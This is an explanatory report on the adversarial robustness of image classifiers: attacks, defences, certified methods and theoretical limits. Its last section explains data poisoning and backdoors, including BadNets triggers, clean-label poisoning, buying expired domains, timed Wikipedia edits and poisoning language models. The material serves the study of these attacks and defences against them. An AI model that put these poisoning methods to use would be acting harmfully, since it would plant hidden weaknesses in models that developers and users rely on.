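A defence can defeat an attack by hiding the gradient without making the model any harder to fool. For example, a program might round every colour value before classification. A tiny change to the input then usually makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to improve the attack. Adding random noise also hides the gradient, by making it differ on every run. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that such obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security.

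An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can get around both obstacles. If the defence contains a step with no useful gradient, the attacker computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of that step. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

Diffusion purification combines both obstacles. It adds noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. *PurSAMERE* (2026) compares three earlier purification defences on CIFAR-10 under an attack with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. Their accuracy fell from 88–93% to 38–48%. The paper's own defence, which avoids randomness, kept 67.9% accuracy under L∞ attacks, but that figure comes from its developers.

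Other defences proved little better than none. Four models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, all from 2019 and 2020 papers, classify between 0% and 1.4% of attacked pictures correctly. Two of those papers appeared at leading conferences, so peer reviewers did not catch the problem.

In more recent and subtler cases, some researchers have added a component to a network that already had adversarial training. The table compares the robust accuracy of the original and extended networks, first under AutoAttack and then under the strongest known attack. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate list.

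| Added component | Original network | Extended, AutoAttack | Extended, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, on the 2023 leader | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE block, on the 2021 leader | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| MeanSparse, on a CIFAR-100 model | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

MeanSparse damps small variations in a network's internal values, and a neural ODE block replaces some of its layers with a differential equation. In all four cases, the component appeared to make the network more robust under AutoAttack, but stronger attacks showed that it had made the network slightly less robust. One of the attacks on the neural ODE block reused perturbations computed on the original network. Bunzel gives the MeanSparse model a robust accuracy of 75.28% and calls it the most robust, although RobustBench lists its best-known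 figure as 73.10%. Outdated scores can therefore still be cited after someone has found a better attack.

Researchers now expect the designers of a defence to try seriously to break it themselves, not just to rerun the attack that defeated the previous version. However, *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an improved purification defence that was tested only against the attack that had defeated its predecessor. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. This makes its scores more reliable, but providers cannot use them to assess such defences.

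### A guarantee from random noise

Certified defences come with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the answer, so the proof also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to obtain such a proof for almost any classifier, provided it works well on noisy pictures.

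The software makes many copies of a picture and adds independent random noise to every colour value of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer then cannot change within an L2 distance of

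R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies of a stop sign get the label "stop sign" while the other 10% get "speed limit". An attacker who moves the picture by a distance d moves every noisy copy with it. Nobody knows the shape of the region that the classifier labels "stop sign", so the proof assumes the worst case, a region with a flat edge at right angles to the move. The share of "stop sign" then falls no lower than Φ(1.28 − d/σ), and the share of "speed limit" rises no higher than Φ(−1.28 + d/σ). These two bounds are equal when d is 1.28σ, or 0.64, so "stop sign" stays ahead at any smaller distance. A classifier with such a flat edge would change its answer there, so nobody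 can prove a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, alters each one by only 0.4 of one level out of 255. The radius would have to be 12.2 to cover every change allowed by an L∞ limit of 8/255. With the same probabilities, that would require a σ of about 9.5. The typical noise would then be more than nine times the full range of a colour value, which is too much for any classifier to recognise a stop sign.

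Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With a radius of 0.5, their classifier gave a correct, certified answer for 49% of the photographs. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

The software can only estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and every answer requires many runs of the model. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be incorrect. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes how an attacker can look for altered pictures that receive a wrong label that is still certified.

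### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification analyses the network's own calculations instead of adding noise. For example, the toy spam filter's score is 2x₁ − x₂ − 3, so an email with four links and one earlier message scores 4. If a spammer can change each count by at most one, the email can have 3 to 5 links and 0 to 2 earlier messages. The lowest possible score is 2·3 − 2 − 3 = 1, which is above zero. This proves that no allowed change can get the email into the inbox, without anyone having to test each one.

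For a deep network, a verifier can compute such ranges layer by layer, but the ranges grow too wide. Two values in one layer may never be high at the same time, but the simple calculation treats them as if they could be. The verifier may then fail to prove that a safe picture is safe.

More exact methods divide the problem into cases. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. If a unit's input could have either sign, the verifier may need to check both cases. Thirty such units give more than a billion combinations, so verifying large networks becomes impractical unless the verifier can rule out many combinations together.

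Developers can make the proof easier by training a network to keep its ranges narrow. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one such network from 2020, with only five layers. Its designers proved that it resists every change of up to 8/255 on 32.24% of the pictures, and it classified 32.64% correctly under attack. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, so it is known far more precisely than the leading model's. But the network classified only 44.7% of unaltered pictures correctly.

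More recent certified methods still have this disadvantage. Huang and colleagues note that these methods often need much more computation per answer or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained models. A provider therefore usually has to choose between a lower accuracy that is proven and a higher one that a better attack might reduce.

### Measuring random changes instead of the worst one

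Some researchers argue that worst-case robustness is the wrong standard for many uses, because a model fails it if even one change among trillions causes an error. Probabilistic robustness instead measures how likely the model is to stay correct when the input is changed at random. A developer can set an acceptable failure rate, such as one in a million, and estimate whether the model meets it.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilistic robustness produced by 13 training methods, using 229 models and seven image datasets. Adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness, often more than methods designed to improve it. Those methods kept higher accuracy on unaltered images but gave less protection against deliberate attacks.

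The measure suits a camera affected by dust or electronic noise. It is much less useful for judging the risk from an attacker, who does not choose changes at random. A provider needs to know which of the two risks a reported percentage measures.

### What an attacker still has to overcome

Adversarial training makes attacks harder. The 2026 model still classifies 91.7% of pictures correctly when the limit is 2 levels, so the attacker has to make larger changes, which people and other checks are more likely to notice. Some of the successful attacks on the 2024 model worked only because they made the picture look like something else to people too.

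How much this helps depends on how many chances the attacker gets. An attacker who must fool the 2024 model with one particular picture will fail about three times out of four. At the same robust accuracy, an attacker who can try ten unrelated pictures and needs only one to work will succeed about 95% of the time.

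## Why sensitivity to small changes persists

The best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures that researchers attack. A better training method could remove this weakness if it comes from the way developers train networks today, but some of it may be permanent if it comes from the pictures themselves or from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have run experiments to find the cause and proved theorems about what no classifier can do, but they have not agreed on what the cause is.

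### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Tiny changes to an input can add up because a model uses many faint patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that these patterns carry real information about the correct label. Ordinary training pushes a network only towards correct answers, so the network learns to use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

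They defined a feature as a function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose there are two classes, with y equal to 1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that its sign tends to match the class. It is robust if the average of

min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)

is also above zero, so that it still tends to match the class after an attacker has made the worst allowed change. A feature that is useful but not robust helps on ordinary pictures and misleads the model under attack.

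To find out whether real pictures contain such features, the researchers took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a new label at random, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat", although people would still see a dog. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, against 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

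In a stricter version, each class always received the same new label; every dog image was labeled a cat, for example. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network trained on these images still scored 43.7%, so the faint perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. On a selection of larger photographs, networks trained on the first version and the stricter one scored 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively.

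The researchers also tried removing the fragile features. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until its internal values in an adversarially trained network matched those of the training picture, then gave it the training picture's label. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to attack. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's internal values, the resulting network had almost no resistance. Fragility therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

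This account also helps explain why perturbations transfer between models, since two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. Perturbations transferred most often to the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

Fragile features explain only part of this sensitivity. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing useful in training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs". A developer who removed every fragile feature from the data might still face them.

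### More features than units

Another possible cause is the way networks store what they have learned. Researchers often treat a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of its internal values. With 20 values, only 20 directions can be at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when few features are active at once, because the interference between them is then small enough to be tolerated.

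An attacker can make the interference large. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2, raising each of them by only 0.1 makes the target appear active at a strength of 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, even though nothing in the picture corresponds to it. Many small contributions add up, as in the linear classifier, but here they come from features inside the network.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack. They used small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, and varied how often the features were active, which changes how much superposition a network uses. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped where features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training in turn reduced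 superposition in these networks.

The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker because nobody has a method for setting its level of superposition, so Gorton and Lewis could only compare versions with different amounts of adversarial training. They used a second network to break the internal values into separate features. This worked better on the more robust versions, which suggests that those had less superposition. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of the sensitivity. If they are right, a robust network can store fewer features than a fragile one of the same size, so making a network robust would either reduce its accuracy or require more computation.

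### Classes that fill most of the space

Salvatore and colleagues studied all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, including ones no camera would produce. To sample these inputs, they repeatedly started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class, such as cat or truck, a probability above 90%. With an ordinary network, nearly all of the resulting pictures still looked like noise to people.

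They then estimated how many dimensions each sample occupied. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the pictures along the main directions in which they differ:

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one direction has a variance of 9 and another has a variance of 1, the ratio is 1.2. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real pictures of a single class. A different method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real pictures.

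A region that extends across nearly every dimension is close to almost any picture. In the researchers' simplified model, a class is a random ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of 3,072. Each dimension it lacks adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random picture. The missing dimensions add about 509 when the ellipsoid has 20 dimensions, but only 2 when it has 3,060. The ellipsoid's limited size also adds some distance, so the total squared distance falls from about 500 to only about 50 as the ellipsoid extends into nearly all the dimensions.

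This account predicts that more robust networks have class regions with fewer dimensions, and that these regions lie further from random pictures. Both predictions held across 18 networks with different levels of robustness. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, still far above that of real pictures. Some of their classes had much lower ratios, and for these the search from noise sometimes produced a recognisable horse, dog or deer.

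The correlation does not show which property causes the other, because nobody had trained the networks specifically to reduce these dimensions. The high dimension may also partly be another measure of the same fragility, because of how the pictures were collected. Each search stops once the network is confident, so if a network is easy to fool, the search stops close to the starting noise and the pictures remain almost as varied as noise. The researchers did repeat the distance measurements starting from real pictures, and the results closely matched those from noise.

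All three accounts could be partly correct, and none implies that the weakness is permanent. They describe what ordinary training produces, and in each case adversarial training reduces the supposed cause. To show that no future method could remove the weakness, researchers need a theorem that covers every possible classifier.

### Rare errors that lie close to most inputs

Several such theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. In many of these spaces, even a region with a small share of the total probability lies close to most points.

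The simplest case uses inputs whose values are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose a classifier makes errors on a share μ of these inputs. Then, whatever the shape of the error region, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

from an error. With σ = 1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the distance is 2.33. An input with 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, typically has a length of √3,072, or about 55. At least half of the inputs can therefore reach an error through a change of about 4% of their typical length.

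To see where the number comes from, suppose the classifier errs whenever an input's first value exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. Half of all inputs have a first value above zero, so raising that value by at most 2.33 moves any of them to the error region. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, implies that if the error region had a different shape but the same probability, at least as many inputs would lie within any given distance of it. So for a region of any shape with that probability, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of it, and at least 99% lie within twice that distance, 4.65.

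Better accuracy helps only a little. If the error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, errors become 10,000 times rarer, but the distance for half of the inputs only about doubles, from 2.33 to 4.75. If the error rate is exactly zero, there is no error region and the theorem sets no limit.

### Whether real pictures meet the conditions

Real photographs do not consist of independent random numbers, so *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) adds random numbers to them. For a given photograph, the paper considers all the copies with normal noise added. These copies meet the theorem's conditions exactly. If a network misclassifies 1% of the copies when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an image that it misclassifies. The noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 picture by 5.54,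 more than 20 times as far.

The theorem covers the noisy copies but guarantees nothing about the clean photograph at their centre. If the decision boundary near the photograph is flat, however, the nearest error is also 0.23 from the photograph. Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the distances to the nearest errors that PGD could find for several networks, and most were close to it. For one ImageNet photograph, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies for a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024.

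These measurements make adversarial examples less surprising, because the examples lie roughly where we would expect from the network's errors under random noise. The measurements don't show that adversarial examples are inevitable, since a better network might make far fewer errors under noise. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training had improved robustness mainly by reducing these errors.

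Other theorems make assumptions about the data as a whole. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) considers a classifier that has to decide which of two spheres with the same centre a point is on. In 3,072 dimensions, if the inner sphere has a radius of 1 and a model of any kind misclassifies 1% of the points on it, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.042.

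However, a classifier can separate the same data perfectly. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes a version in which the outer sphere has a radius of 1.3. A classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 never makes a mistake, and no change smaller than 0.15 can cause one. The limit of 0.042 applies only to classifiers that already make errors.

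*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends this type of argument to pictures whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Its conclusion requires that the data are not too concentrated in small parts of the space, as *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) explains. Natural photographs may well be too concentrated. If pictures of a class vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions out of thousands, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, they occupy a tiny part of the space.

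Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth generator produces the pictures. The generator turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into a picture, and a small change to the list changes the picture only slightly. If a classifier divides these pictures into two equally common classes, the Gaussian theorem implies that at least 68% of the lists in either class are within a distance of 1 from a list in the other. This distance is fairly small, since a list of 100 such numbers is typically about 10 away from the list of all zeros. If the generator is smooth enough, the two pictures also differ only slightly.

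This applies to every classifier, but it depends on how smooth the generator is. According to the 2020 paper on image distributions, the theory does not apply if pictures lie on a low-dimensional surface that is not smooth, because pictures from different classes may then not come from nearby lists. A changed answer may also be correct, since a nearby list might produce a genuine picture of the other class.

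*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, concludes that concentration of measure probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. A robust classifier may exist even when current algorithms have difficulty finding it.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. They constructed a task in which the class y is 1 or −1 and the input contains one strong clue and many faint ones. The strong clue equals y with probability p (0.95 in their example) and −y otherwise. Each faint clue is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average only slightly above or below zero, depending on the class.

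For example, 10,000 faint clues might each average 0.03 for class 1 and −0.03 for class −1. The sign of any single clue is right only 51% of the time. But the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An accurate classifier will rely on the faint clues because together they are more reliable than the strong one.

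An attacker who can change every clue by 0.06 can shift the faint ones from an average of 0.03 to −0.03. They now look exactly like faint clues from the other class, and the mean has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The strong clue barely changes, since 0.06 is small compared with its value of 1 or −1.

The theorem limits how well any classifier can handle this attack. If its error rate on ordinary data is e, then

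robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the fraction p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has an error rate of 1%, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the limit rises to 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose clues disagree. Suppose the strong clue indicates class 1 and the faint clues indicate class −1. This happens for 5% of ordinary inputs of class −1, because the strong clue is wrong that often, and for 95% of attacked inputs of class 1. The classifier cannot tell these two groups apart. If it follows the strong clue, it will be right about the attacked inputs and wrong about the ordinary ones, and the attacked ones are 19 times as common within their class. Each additional percentage point of ordinary error can therefore raise robust accuracy by at most 19 points.

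More training data cannot remove this conflict, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of how the data arise. But in this example, a classifier that ignores the faint clues has 95% accuracy both with and without the attack, less than five percentage points below the best accuracy possible without the attack. The theorem rules out a classifier that is near-perfect in both conditions, but still allows one that is robust and useful.

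The result also depends on the strong clue being wrong 5% of the time. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate even under attack. Ilyas and colleagues describe another constructed dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and fragile. Nobody has measured how reliable the robust clues in natural photographs are, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how much accuracy an image classifier has to lose to become robust.

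There is some evidence that real data behave similarly. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when they had few training pictures, especially of handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full datasets. The lower ordinary accuracy of defended models on the CIFAR leaderboards fits this pattern, but it could also result from imperfect training methods, so it does not establish a permanent conflict between accuracy and robustness.

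### The example of human vision

A theorem that covers every classifier also covers people, because they recognise objects in pictures. Salvatore and colleagues note that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. If human vision resists all such changes, then a robust classifier of natural pictures exists, and the theorems cannot rule one out for changes of this size. Either natural pictures do not meet the theorems' conditions, or the limits the theorems set are too loose to matter.

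However, the evidence for this resistance is incomplete, because researchers design perturbations using a network's gradients and have no comparable way to calculate the worst change for a human brain.

People may also trade some accuracy for robustness. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human vision is consistent with their theorem and doesn't show that a classifier can be both robust and as accurate as the best models.

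People also decide what counts as a mistake. A perturbed picture of a dog still counts as a dog because people see one, even if it contains patterns that normally indicate a cat. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. A network can't learn from the labels alone which patterns people would ignore, so developers have to add that information, as they do when they choose the perturbation limit for adversarial training.

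### When a robust classifier exists but is hard to find

In 2018, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn argued that adversarial examples could result from limits on computation. A robust classifier might exist, and the training data might contain enough information to identify it, but finding it could take too many steps. Daniely summarises their work as identifying cases in which robust training takes more computation than ordinary training. This would explain why robust models are hard to obtain, without implying that they are impossible. The result applies to particular tasks, which may not include recognising natural photographs.

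The two spheres show that a robust classifier can exist and still be hard to find by training. Measuring a point's distance from the centre is enough to tell which sphere it belongs to, but *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reports that standard networks are extremely difficult to train robustly on these data when the number of dimensions is large. The paper's method, which compares distances between data points, produces a nearly perfect classifier even under attack.

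Another group of theorems concerns networks before training, when their parameters are usually random. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies random convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same weights at many positions. It proves that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step on the input is enough to reverse such a network's choice between two classes.

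The length of this step does not grow with the size of the picture. A picture with four times as many values is about twice as far from zero, so the same step is smaller relative to the picture. Daniely and Mehalel explain that this is essentially the smallest step that could work, because even a random linear classifier requires one of about this size.

The argument is that the output is probably close to zero, the gradient is probably not too small, and the gradient changes little nearby. For example, suppose the output is at most 1, the gradient has a length of 0.5, and it changes by no more than a third of that length within a distance of 4. Moving that distance against the gradient lowers the output by at least 4 × 0.5 × 2/3, or about 1.33, so a positive output becomes negative and the class changes.

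The proof requires a fixed number of layers whose width does not increase too much from one to the next. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the common units that output zero for negative inputs. An earlier theorem in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities on SO(d)* (Daniely, 2025) covers those units but does not show how to find the perturbation.

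A network with random parameters has not learned to recognise anything, so these theorems show only that training starts from a fragile network. Training could in principle remove the fragility, but ordinary training does not. Daniely cites proofs that adversarial examples also exist in some trained networks, but those networks have only two layers.

### Learning to resist a known set of changes

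Other theorems show that robust learning is possible in principle. They compare a learner with the best classifier in a chosen class, such as all networks of a particular design. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of two labels. For straight lines that divide a plane, as in the toy spam filter, it is 3.

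Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that a learner can handle any perturbations it knows in advance whenever the VC dimension is finite. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, explain that the number of examples the 2019 method needs might grow exponentially with this dimension. They proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. Another researcher had independently proved this slightly earlier for classes that contain a perfectly robust classifier.

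The 2019 work showed that the simplest method can fail. This method, an idealised form of adversarial training, chooses the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on attacked training examples. For some classes, every method that must choose a classifier from the class fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train many classifiers and take their majority vote. Each classifier learns from a random subset of the training data, which includes any given example with probability one half.

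To measure the errors, they leave out one example at a time, train on the others, and check whether any allowed change to the missing example causes a mistake. If some classifier in the class makes no such mistakes on any of the examples, the number of failures is at most 60 times the VC dimension, however many examples there are. For the straight lines, this means at most 180 failures, which is 1% of 18,000 examples or 0.1% of 180,000.

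The proof works because each classifier correctly classifies its own training examples under every allowed change, so it can make mistakes only on examples that its subset left out. It can therefore get a given set of r examples wrong only if its subset omits all r, which is true of at most one in 2ʳ subsets. A class with a low VC dimension also allows relatively few patterns of mistakes, so classifiers that make many mistakes are too rare to make the vote wrong on many examples.

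This theorem does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues. If the most robust classifier in the class is wrong 5% of the time under attack, the learner can only be expected to approach 5%. The theorem also assumes that someone can find the best classifier for the attacked examples in each subset, which nobody can do exactly for a large network. The exact method uses every possible subset, so ten examples require 1,024 classifiers. The learner also has to know which changes the attacker may make, but real attackers can use stickers, cropping or anything else that works.

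### What is proved and what is observed

The theorems are compatible because they answer different questions under different conditions.

| Result | Conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian theorem, as Ford and colleagues apply it | Pictures with normal noise added, and a classifier that makes some errors on them | At least half of the noisy pictures are close to an error |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator produces the pictures | Every classifier's robustness has an upper limit |
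| Tsipras and colleagues | One fairly reliable robust clue and many faint ones | High ordinary accuracy forces low robust accuracy |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Random parameters, a fixed number of layers and smooth activations | One small gradient step usually changes the answer |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | A known set of changes and a class with finite VC dimension | A learner can approach the best robust accuracy in the class without needing many more examples |

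None of these theorems shows that a deep network trained on natural photographs must remain vulnerable to changes of up to 8/255. The Japanese ministries' "cannot" is therefore unproven for this kind of attack. The evidence for it is that researchers have been trying to build resistant networks since 2013, and the best ones still fail often. Developers of a resistant network might have to accept lower accuracy on unaltered photographs, and they would still need a practical way to train it.

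## How poisoned data changes what a model learns

In data poisoning, an attacker places crafted material in the data that a model learns from, and the developer's own training builds a weakness into the model's parameters. Everyone who uses the model then gets the weakness with it, whereas an attacker who perturbs a picture leaves the model unchanged. A developer could in principle avoid poisoning by checking all the data, but a language model learns from far more text than people can read.

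### How a few examples move the parameters

The toy spam filter computed a score of 2x₁ − x₂ − 3 from the number of links, x₁, and the number of earlier messages, x₂. Suppose we add a third input, x₃, which is 1 if the email contains a certain rare phrase and 0 if it doesn't. No ordinary email contains the phrase, and the weight on x₃ starts at zero.

An attacker now adds spam emails to the training data, each containing the phrase and labeled "legitimate". Each has four links and no earlier messages, so it scores 5 and its loss is about 5.01. The loss rises at a rate of 3.97 per unit of the weight on links, and 0.99 per unit of either the constant or the weight on the phrase. With a step size of 0.1, one poisoned email moves the phrase's weight from 0 to −0.10. It also lowers the weight on links and the constant, which makes the filter worse at classifying ordinary emails, so training on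 those emails pushes the two values back up. Ordinary emails don't affect the phrase's weight, because x₃ is zero in all of them.

If ordinary emails keep the other parameters fixed, the phrase's weight falls below −5 after about 60 such steps. An email with four links and the phrase then reaches the inbox. Emails without the phrase get the same scores as before, so an accuracy test on ordinary emails does not detect the change.

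In this example, 60 steps are enough whether the filter also learns from ten thousand ordinary emails or ten million. Large networks use the same parameters for many patterns, so ordinary examples can disturb what a network learned from poisoned ones. Measuring the size of this effect requires experiments.

### Broad damage, chosen targets and triggers

Some attackers want to make a model worse in general. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes early attacks that altered a spam filter's training data so that the filter blocked legitimate messages, and others that taught an intrusion detector to raise alarms about harmless traffic. Developers can usually notice this kind of damage. In another experiment the paper cites, poisoning 10% of the data made a network misclassify one class 99% of the time, which any test of that class would reveal.

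Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers for particular inputs, such as photographs of one person. The developer's test set probably doesn't contain those inputs, so measured accuracy stays the same. The attacker doesn't have to alter anything once the model is in use.

A backdoor, such as the one the rare phrase opened in the spam filter, gives the attacker more freedom than targeted poisoning, because it works on any input that contains the trigger.

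In the spam example, a person who read the poisoned emails would see that their labels were wrong. Clean-label poisoning is harder to spot because the labels are correct. For example, an attacker could add a faint perturbation to a correctly labelled photograph of a speed-limit sign, so that a network's internal values for it resemble those for one particular stop sign. A person checking the data would still see a speed-limit sign with the right label, but a network trained on enough such pictures may learn to classify that stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The attack can work because networks learn from patterns that people cannot see, as Ilyas and colleagues showed with their relabelled pictures.

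A similar attack is possible with text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that teaches a language model how to respond to specific prompts without ever showing it those responses in training. A filter that searched the training data for the unwanted responses would therefore not find them.

### A yellow square on a stop sign

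The BadNets experiments assumed that a customer pays another company to train a network or downloads one that somebody else trained. The customer chooses the network's design and checks its accuracy on private test pictures. A dishonest trainer therefore has to fit the backdoor into that design without lowering the accuracy.

Gu and colleagues first poisoned the training data of a network that classifies handwritten digits. They added copies of training pictures with a false label and a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, then trained the network as usual. They tested all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. On unaltered digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the 0.5% of a network trained without the poisoned pictures. When the trigger was present, the network gave the attacker's chosen label at least 99.9% of the time.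 Some units in its first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

The researchers then trained a network to find and classify American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on unaltered signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | not applicable |
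| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

With the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on unaltered speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The averages don't show this drop, but a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed it. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

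Eykholt and colleagues had to compute stop-sign stickers that would fool an honestly trained network. A dishonest trainer can choose almost any object as the trigger, because the network learns to respond to it. Making networks resistant to small perturbations would not necessarily prevent this, since classifiers are supposed to treat visible objects as important. But Gu and colleagues let the attacker change any part of the training, and in the digit experiments they sometimes had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work. Someone who can only publish web pages has much less control over training.

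### Ways into the training data

To poison a model through the web, an attacker has to get material into a dataset that developers will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two ways to do this.

The first is to buy expired web domains that still appear in datasets of image links and captions. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71% were on expired domains. The researchers estimated that an attacker could control 0.01% of this dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. A newer dataset, COYO-700M, was already vulnerable when it was released because collecting the links had taken nearly a year.

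The buyer of a domain can change the images but not the captions, so the researchers tested whether changing images alone could poison a model. They chose 1,000 images with suitable captions, on domains costing at most $1,000 in total, replaced them in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a model on it. The replaced images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model gave a particular picture the attacker's chosen label in 60% of attempts.

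The second way is to time an edit to a public source. Volunteers usually undo malicious changes to Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies, and a change made just before an article is copied stays in that copy. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. They calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles and between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in the other languages they examined. They made no edits, and the real figures would probably be lower because Wikipedia limits the number of edits and bans abusive users.

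Fine-tuning needs much less data than the first stage of training, so each example has more influence. Outside contractors often write these examples, and an attacker might become one of these contractors. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words or phrases as negative.
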